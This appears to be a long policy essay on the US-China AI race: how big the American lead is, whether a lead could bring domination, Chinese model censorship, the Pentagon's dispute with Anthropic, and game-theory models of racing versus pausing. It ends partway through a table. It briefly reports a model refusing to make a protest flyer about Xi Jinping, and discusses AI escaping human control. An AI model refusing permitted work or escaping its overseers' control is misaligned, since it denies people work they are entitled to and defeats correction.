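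Copying is probably an important reason Chinese models stay close to American ones, given how much less compute China has. It also explains why followers can keep closing gaps without ever taking the lead. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, but by then OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models. Interconnects describes open-weight models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

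None of this rules out runaway growth later, and measuring the US lead in months could hide it. If the leader in Illustration 3 began to double its capability every month, the follower's lag would shrink from 3.5 months and settle at about two, but the leader would be 4.5 times as capable as the follower instead of twice as capable.

### From better models to domination

The strongest version of the argument for racing says that the country with the best AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. To get from better models to that kind of power, a country would have to:

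1. build a large enough lead in AI;
2. use it to design weapons or attacks that its rivals couldn't withstand;
3. build and deploy them in sufficient numbers;
4. overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons;
5. do all this before its rivals could copy the technology or stop the project;
6. keep the AI under its own control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single improvement in AI would be enough for a decisive advantage. They imagine AI capability rising through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. If each level were one doubling, 15 levels would take 54 months at METR's rate, far longer than any current measure of the lead. With runaway growth, as in Illustration 2, the leader could gain 15 levels while the follower gained less than one. The case for a decisive advantage therefore depends heavily on recursive self-improvement.

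Even then, the diminishing returns that Arbel and Tokson expect might slow growth before the lead was large enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that such returns would make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it, though they recognise that AI might find better training methods fast enough to outweigh this. Whether it can is still unknown, and that matters more than whether America's present lead is three months or nine.

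The leader would then have to turn a large lead in AI into military strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses and concluded that countries are unlikely to turn AI into military dominance quickly. Countries have to build important weapons, such as drones, in large numbers. Rendall and colleagues mention a similar objection, that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. China's factories would matter here, because America might design a much better drone and still have fewer drones than China.

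People who expect superintelligence can answer that it would also design better factories and robots to work in them. But someone would have to build the first of these with existing equipment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think slow progress in robotics is a reason to doubt that this could happen fast enough, at least in the near future.

Cyberattacks could avoid the delay, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. An AI that could shut down a rival's power grid and military communications might give its owner a great advantage within days. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have so far seldom had much effect on wars, even when the countries fighting were skilled at them. But most of those attacks predate AI that could attack computers by itself, so they may not be a good guide. The leader also wouldn't be the only country with such an AI. Epoch AI reported in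 October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had turned newly published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

Nuclear weapons are probably the biggest obstacle. Rendall and colleagues mention the fear that AI could find and destroy them, which Aschenbrenner's argument relies on, and the fear of an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat both methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. The rival has the easier task, since with several hundred warheads it could still destroy several cities if only one in 100 got through.

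But America might not have to carry out the attack. If China's leaders became convinced that America could destroy their nuclear forces, they might give in to its demands. For this to work, America would have to prove it had this ability without revealing enough for China to prevent the attack.

Rivals would also have time to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that, besides stealing the leader's models, rivals might sabotage its data centres or fire missiles at them, which could stop the work at once. Attacking a nuclear power in this way would be enormously risky, but a country might do it if it otherwise expected to be at the leader's mercy.

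To respond, a rival would first have to notice that the leader was pulling away. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that people often misjudge what it can do, so a rival might notice too late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI could help companies defend themselves against theft and sabotage, and that nobody knows how far countries would go to stop each other.

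Finally, a country can't dominate others with an AI it doesn't control. Very fast self-improvement offers the best chance of a decisive lead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would also make loss of control more likely.

They don't consider any of these objections conclusive, and they lower their estimate of the benefits of racing only modestly. That seems reasonable. If each of the six steps has a 70 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all six is only about 12 percent. Someone who thinks superintelligence could solve almost any problem would give most of the steps a much higher chance, and at 95 percent each the total would be about 74 percent. But even a 12 percent chance of one country dominating the world would be reason enough for every other country to take the possibility seriously.

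AI could also shift power greatly without giving any country a decisive advantage. The leading country might have better intelligence, faster-growing industries and weapons that win most battles short of a nuclear war. AI could then decide which countries are most powerful, but there would be much less reason to think that a lost lead is lost for good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that losing would be far less frightening in that case, because the winner couldn't dominate all the other countries together, and they might catch up in time.

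## Would a Chinese lead be worse for the world than an American one?

Americans can vote out their leaders and criticise them in print without going to prison, and Chinese people can't, which is a strong reason to prefer the American system. But it doesn't settle whether China would use a dominant position worse than America would, or how much extra risk of catastrophe is worth accepting to keep China from getting one. A government can treat its own people badly without being the greater threat to others, and stopping even a much worse government may not be worth risking human extinction.

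### What Beijing does with AI

The Communist Party allows no rivals for power and controls China's courts and news media. In the western region of Xinjiang, police used cameras, phone checks and databases to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, for detention camps. AI makes this kind of rule cheaper, because software can read messages and monitor cameras, work that once needed informers and guards. It could also make such rule permanent, if Aschenbrenner is right that robot soldiers would never refuse an order. China's leaders would not need a coup to establish it, whereas an American president would first have to get past elections, judges and Congress.

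Beijing already controls what Chinese AI can tell people about politics. Its 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies had registered 611 AI services with the regulator by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations each. Many of the questions were about protests, dissidents and other subjects that Beijing censors. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. Some answers were worse than refusals, such as one Chinese model's description of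 Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Chinese companies train their models on text that is already censored, so some of this gap could exist even without pressure on the companies. Pan and Xu therefore asked the same questions in English. The models refused less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two countries' models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. Both results suggest, but can't prove, that political rules explain part of the gap. Most of the models in the study date from 2023.

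More recent tests suggest that the censorship falls mainly on Chinese speakers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that this model, which Moonshot released in November 2025, agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. Most subjects are also unaffected. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused only about 2.5 percent of English prompts across a broad range of social issues in mid-2025.

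Counting a model's refusals misses subtler propaganda. When Estonian researchers asked DeepSeek about Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, its answer mentioned international concern only vaguely and added, without being asked, that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue", according to *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*.

Foreign developers may be able to remove some of this bias. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the San Francisco company CTGT trained a new model on a DeepSeek model's answers. The DeepSeek model's answer had been that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but the new model's answer was that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models, so the result may not hold for others.

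American models have picked up some authoritarian censorship too. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models from DeepSeek and five American companies. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism in countries that restrict speech, compared with 14 percent in freer ones, although the testers were in Australia. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. An American lead therefore wouldn't be enough to keep Beijing's censorship out of AI. But if America dominated the world, it would matter more whether its AI could criticise its own president, as Claude did in this test.

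These tests are good evidence that Beijing will shape AI to protect its rule at home, but weaker evidence of what it would do to other countries if it had a decisive strategic advantage.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American checks on power were also tested in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that in late 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans.

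On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its contractors, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label.

The Trump administration accused Anthropic of trying to dictate military policy, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The administration objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that this creates uncertainty about technology that missions depend on. The Pentagon's position also has a democratic argument behind it, since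 voters can remove a president who misuses AI but can't remove Anthropic's chief executive.

American courts disagreed about the government's response. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the response was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She wrote that an empty appeal to national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security just before declaring it a threat, and that his department kept negotiating with it afterwards.

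On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate label, under a broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic's ability to change Claude's behaviour in each new version was a risk under that law, however good the company's intentions. It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably do so.

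It is hard to imagine a Chinese company publicly refusing the military's demands, suing it and winning in one of two courts, as Anthropic did. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic. But the appeals court left Anthropic's label in place, and Hegseth had told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. One company's refusal does little to protect Americans from surveillance if its competitors will do the work.

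Racing could weaken these checks further. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the label, partly because it didn't want judges managing how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". If courts came to see competition with China as a similar emergency, they might defer to the government for decades. America could then lose some of the freedoms that made its victory seem preferable, even if it won the race.

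### Who would be worse abroad?

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans. Its terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. People in Brazil or Indonesia can't vote in American elections, so some of the checks that make America's government better would do little to protect them from it.

Those checks still help foreigners indirectly. American journalists can expose abuses abroad, and a new president can reverse a predecessor's policy. China's leaders face much less pressure to correct their mistakes, which is probably the best reason to fear Chinese domination more than American domination.

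But how a government treats its own citizens is an imperfect guide to how it would treat other countries. Amodei has acknowledged that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their government. Evidence about China's aims abroad, such as its claim to Taiwan, is more relevant to whether other countries should fear it.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He was responding to Amodei's September 2026 essay, which argued that a Chinese lead would enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He wants the argument to identify a specific gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from.

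Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. His criticism of Amodei is fair, because turning a lead in AI into military domination takes many uncertain steps, but America would have to take the same steps. Which country is ahead matters much less if leads are too small or too short to let either one dominate, and a great deal if a lead could bring domination. Doubts about how likely that is don't show that a Chinese lead would be no worse than an American one.

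Many other countries would rather neither superpower dominated. Foreign Affairs describes middle powers that want to build AI independently of both countries and their rivalry. AI Now Institute's *China in Global Tech Discourse* objects that talk of a "values war" between America and China implies that the rest of the world has no values. Many foreign developers build on Chinese models, so they evidently find Chinese AI tolerable, though they may choose it only for its price.

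### "Yellow Techno-Peril"

American politicians don't always separate China's government from the country as a whole. In June 2026 Representative Brian Mast called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir, went further in 2025, telling investment analysts that "we are at war with China" (quoted in Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*).

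Kerry McInerney, who studied American coverage of the AI race in 2022 and 2023, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that rhetoric about the race revives an old fear of Asian peoples overrunning the West, once called the "Yellow Peril". She says it presents the race as a clash between civilisations that can't cooperate. In 2023, for example, an American general said that his country, unlike some others, had a moral compass because it was "a Judeo-Christian society". She also says the rhetoric treats Chinese people, including Chinese Americans, as extensions of the Chinese state.

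McInerney gives examples of the harm this can do. In 1982, when many Americans feared competition from Japanese carmakers, two Detroit autoworkers beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, to death and blamed him for lost jobs. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. MIT Technology Review found that 88 percent of the people charged under the initiative were of Chinese heritage.

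These cases show how suspicion of a foreign rival can hurt Asian Americans, but they don't show that talk of an AI race has had the same effect. Chin's murder came decades before modern AI, and the China Initiative was about espionage in general. McInerney analysed language and did not measure changes in violence or prosecutions.

She also accepts that criticism of China's authoritarian politics is legitimate, so her argument is compatible with the view that a Chinese lead would be worse. She identifies a harm of the race framing that its supporters seldom consider. This harm could even weaken America's position in the race, because American labs recruit Chinese researchers, who have less reason to move to a country that treats them as potential spies.

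### How much extra risk would the difference justify?

If Chinese domination would be worse than American domination, the risk worth taking to prevent it depends on how much worse, because racing might replace Chinese domination with American domination. The table illustrates this with invented scores for three opinions, on a scale where 0 is a future in which neither country dominates and 100 is human extinction. It assumes that racing makes Chinese domination 20 percentage points less likely and American domination 20 points more likely, and shows how large an increase in the risk of extinction would cancel out the benefit.

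| Opinion | Chinese domination | American domination | Extra risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China would be a permanent tyrant and America fairly harmless | 80 | 10 | 14 points |
| China would be clearly worse, but America would do real harm | 40 | 15 | 5 points |
| Both would abuse their power | 40 | 35 | 1 point |

In the middle row, for example, the difference between the scores is 25, and 20 percent of 25 is 5. Even someone who thought Chinese domination was as bad as extinction and American domination was no loss should accept at most 20 points of extra risk. Racing might also lead to American domination when neither country would otherwise have dominated, which counts as a loss in every row.

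The comparison between governments matters only if the winner can control its AI. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, armies and alliances. If America lost control, the nationality of the company that built the AI would make little difference to the people living under it.

A developer's nationality could still affect the likelihood of losing control of AI. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Some evidence suggests that Chinese models have weaker safeguards. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, American government testers found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking and to prompts that get around their safety rules. But resisting malicious users isn't the same as staying under human control, and American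 companies could lose any safety advantage if they cut corners to stay ahead.

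## Does game theory say that both sides must race?

Game theory doesn't imply that America and China must race. It can show which choice is best for each country once someone has assigned a value to every outcome, and racing is best under some values but not others. Whether it is best depends mostly on how much racing adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both countries.

People who say that America has no choice but to race usually think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, sums up their reasoning: if we don't build AGI, someone else will, which would be worse, so we can't stop even though we would like to. The post denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and we can check this by writing down the payoffs.

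### Why racing can look like the only choice

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do this for the pro-racing view before criticising it. Their table is adapted here to America and China. America's payoff comes first in each box, and higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| America races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

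A country that races alone gets 4, because it can hope to dominate its rival, which gets 0. If China holds back, America gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, America gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. So racing is better for America whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both countries race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

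Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking the promise. Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" for much the same reason.

### Adding a shared catastrophe

In the table, a race is only slightly worse for both countries than mutual restraint. But if racing led to loss of control over a superintelligence, both countries would suffer, no matter which one built it.

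Let *d* be the expected loss to each country from such a catastrophe if only one of them races, and *D* the expected loss to each if both do. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 5 percent chance of losing 30 points is an expected loss of 1.5 points. Subtracting these losses gives a new table.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | −*d*, 4 − *d* |
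| America races | 4 − *d*, −*d* | 2 − *D*, 2 − *D* |

If China holds back, America gets 3 by holding back and 4 − *d* by racing, so racing is the worse choice when *d* is more than 1.

If China races, America gets −*d* by holding back and 2 − *D* by racing, so holding back is better when *D* is more than *d* + 2. America can't avoid the risk that China creates, so it should count only the risk that its own racing would add, *D* − *d*, and compare that with the 2 points it gains by not letting China race alone.

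Suppose *d* is 1.5. America's best choice then depends on how much worse the risk becomes when both countries race.

| America's payoff when *d* = 1.5 | *D* = 2 | *D* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only America races | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Only China races | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Both race | 0 | −2 |

When *D* is 2, America does better by holding back if China holds back (3 rather than 2.5) and by racing if China races (0 rather than −1.5). This is a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. Both hold back in one, and both race in the other. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

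With these numbers, America should hold back only if it thinks China is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. Serious doubt that China will hold back is therefore enough to start a race that neither country wants, though a small doubt is not. If *D* were 3, a likelihood above 50 percent would be enough, because falling into a race by mistake would no longer be much better than being the only one to hold back.

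When *D* is 4, holding back is best even if America is certain that China will race. This is hard to accept, because China then gets 2.5 and America gets −1.5, but America would get −2 by racing. The result requires a second racer to add a great deal of danger. If the two countries' projects carried equal and independent risks, *D* would be at most twice *d*, so restraint would always be best only if *d* were more than 2. The requirement is easier to meet if competition makes each country more careless than it would be alone.

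If *d* is 0.5 and *D* is 3, each country wants to race only if the other doesn't. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each country then has a reason to convince its rival that it will race no matter what.

All these thresholds come from invented payoffs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on anything but the order of their numbers. The derivation shows which comparisons matter, but it can't show whether the real value of *d* is above 1.

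### Is the real race a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it is, at least for superintelligence. People want to race because they expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that this expectation also makes a race so dangerous, partly because a country that fears such an advantage may go to war to prevent it. If they are right, raising the prize in the table also raises *d* and *D*.

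Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their own table. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. A country whose rival holds back then gets 3 whether it races or not. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because in the revised table racing is never worse than holding back, and it is still better against a country that races (1 instead of 0). A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race. The table favors racing because it subtracts the danger only when both countries race, but a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI. If a lone racer created even a small shared risk, the game would become a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also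 note that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

They decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think this situation is unrealistic, because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. The tables can't show this influence because they assume both countries choose at the same time. In reality, China can watch what America does for years before deciding.

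If America were already confident that China would hold back, most of this would be unnecessary, and America would only have to compare 3 with 4 − *d*. A person who thinks China isn't trying to reach superintelligence can therefore still want America to race, but only if they believe the risk from America's own project is small.

### Cutting safety to win

Countries can also take a position between racing and holding back, because they can decide how much safety work to do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

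The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone. For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3, so it beats a more careful team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.6, which scores 0.1. The world then faces a 50 percent chance of disaster.

How far teams cut safety depends on how many teams there are, what they know about each other, and their enmity, which runs from 0 (a team doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when teams' capabilities vary between 0 and 1.

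| | Teams don't know even their own capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger, because a team that can accept its rival's success has less reason to risk a disaster to win. The comparison between an American and a Chinese victory therefore matters even to people who care only about safety, since the more each country fears the other's victory, the more risk it will take.

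Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But more teams can make it safer if capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does, and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

In the model, teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts safety just enough that the runner-up doesn't think it worthwhile to cut its own safety to overtake. At full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.9 leaves a 10 percent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70 percent chance. Teams that don't know their relative positions can't calculate how much safety they need to give up.

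This supports Anthropic's claim that a long lead makes caution easier. But each team's capability is fixed in the model, so it doesn't show that hurrying is a good way to get a long lead. A country that cut safety to pull ahead would take on the risk immediately, and would gain security later only if its rival didn't speed up too. The model also assumes that someone will build the AI, so it can't show whether countries might agree to wait.

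### When a pause serves both countries

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. A country's best choice depends on four variables:

- **The capability gap** is how far the leading country is ahead. A larger gap makes the leader more likely to win if both countries make the same choice.
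- **The winner's advantage** runs from 0, when the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence** is the harm to each country, measured against the value of winning safely. A cost of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- **Technological uncertainty** is doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can. When it is high, a lead or a burst of speed does less to secure victory.

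Roussel and colleagues assume that a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a country that pauses has none. They find four possible outcomes. The ranges in the table come from their formulas for a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty (0.1 on their scale). In the last column, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

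| Outcome | What the countries do | Cost at which it arises if they are level | Cost at which it arises if one leads clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Doesn't arise |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Doesn't arise | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

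Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, arises when both countries fear losing the race more than they fear the catastrophe. In Trust, each country will pause if it expects the other to, as in the trust dilemma above. In Safe Harmony, the catastrophe would be so bad that a pause is the only stable outcome.

American opponents of a slowdown fear Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and has little to gain from taking risks. The laggard races because it will probably lose unless it takes risks. Since America leads, it would be the country that paused. But in this example Safe Harmony replaces Subversion once the cost is above 3.6, because the laggard then prefers a safe defeat to a dangerous victory. If the countries were level, a mutual pause would still depend on trust at a cost of 4. A clear lead can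 therefore make a mutual pause harder or easier to achieve, depending on how bad both countries think losing control would be.

A pause becomes possible with less fear of a catastrophe if there is less to win. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched countries reach the Trust outcome when the harm from a catastrophe is about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling technological uncertainty has about the same effect. Confident forecasts of superintelligence therefore matter politically, because a government that is sure a sprint would succeed has more reason to start one.

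The assumed 15 percent is one of the weaker parts of the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. But those surveys were about advanced AI in general, so they are a poor guide to how much risk racing adds. A lower figure favours racing in some respects but not all. With a risk of 5 percent, evenly matched countries reach the Trust outcome only at a cost of 2.9, but they reach Safe Harmony at 5.2. This is because the speed a country gains in the model is proportional to the risk it takes, so a small risk gives only a small advantage.

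The assumption that a pause removes all risk is too optimistic. In the model, one country still gets superintelligence after a pause, and that superintelligence might escape researchers' control even after they have studied it for a few more years.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious harm, so a stable pause may be closer than people think. They cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern in 2023 about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and President Biden's executive order of the same year. Trump has since revoked that order, which makes the American trend much less clear. The warning about human survival in the Chinese Communist Party's journal in November 2026 is better evidence for their view, but a warning in a journal requires far less sacrifice from a government than a pause does.

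### What happens when countries can respond

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reduces the choice to one inequality. Two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating, which means giving less attention to risk. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

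*A* is the value of getting AGI first and *B* the value of getting it second. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of getting AGI first, and each country loses *c* if either accelerates. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and *x* is 25 percent. Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth a quarter of the 8-point difference, or 2 points. If *c* is 1, both countries should accelerate, but if it is 3, they are in a trust dilemma.

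In this model, restraint is never the best response to a rival that accelerates. This follows from the assumption that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so *D* equals *d*. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations and acknowledge that coming second may have advantages. If Chinese companies can copy American advances within months, *A* and *B* may be close for most purposes, in which case accelerating gains a country little.

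The RAND report then has the countries choose in repeated rounds. AGI may arrive in any round and end the game, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI. Suppose accelerating alone would gain a country a net 1 point if AGI arrived in that round. If the chance of AGI's arrival is 10 percent, steady development has to earn only 0.11 points more per round than accelerating would for restraint to be worthwhile. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn a full point more. So restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

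Steady development may not earn a country more than accelerating, since a country that accelerated alone might have better products to sell. In that case, cooperation needs a threat. Both countries might hold back on the understanding that if either accelerates, both will do so from then on. The threat works only if the countries expect the game to last and each can find out what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification. The threat would do little to deter a country that expected a short secret sprint to end the race. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate as AI develops, and also finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

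In September 2026, two economists responded directly to Dario Amodei's call for pacing with *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). They asked whether two companies that care only about profit could slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the most capable AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment, and the danger doesn't decrease as AI gets further ahead of safety research.

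Suppose profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both companies raced, and by 8 percent if both paced themselves, advancing only as fast as safety research. If racing carried a constant yearly risk of disaster above 2 percent, both companies would be better off pacing forever than racing forever. But each might still be tempted to get ahead of the other, so they wouldn't necessarily pace.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies race if the danger is low. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. Between these levels, both are equilibria, so the companies might race simply because each expects the other to. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but the companies can still end up in a dangerous race even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

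The model leaves out harm to the public, and pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies cared about that harm too. A government that took its citizens' lives into account would therefore have more reason to hold back than a company does. But a government may also fear conquest, which is worse than losing customers. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to America and China, but they didn't design the model for them.

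*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also finds that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide its best AI until it releases it, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues instead found that knowledge is dangerous, but teams in their model choose once and can use what they know only to decide how much safety to give up. The companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can notice that a rival has sped up and respond. America and China are more like the companies, since they will have many chances to change course. Greater openness would probably help them if it came with some way to respond, but learning that a rival was close behind could still make a leader hurry.

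### How people and AI models play the game

Real people may not calculate as carefully as the players in these models. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

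The player who had gone further won 100 points, far more than the 0.6 to 2.4 points available in a round. But Unsafe choices created a risk that the winner would lose everything. That risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for a player who chose it half the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in how often people chose Unsafe between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, though they had predicted that people would choose it less often at 90 percent. People did choose it more often in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later. A person's general willingness to gamble, measured with a separate task, didn't predict their choices in the race.

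They then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted, and the clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. People would behave this way in a trust dilemma, although the pattern doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and the result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. After choosing Unsafe themselves, however, players who were further ahead were more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the idea that a country in second place will take the most risks.

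In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game and compared them with the people in the earlier experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
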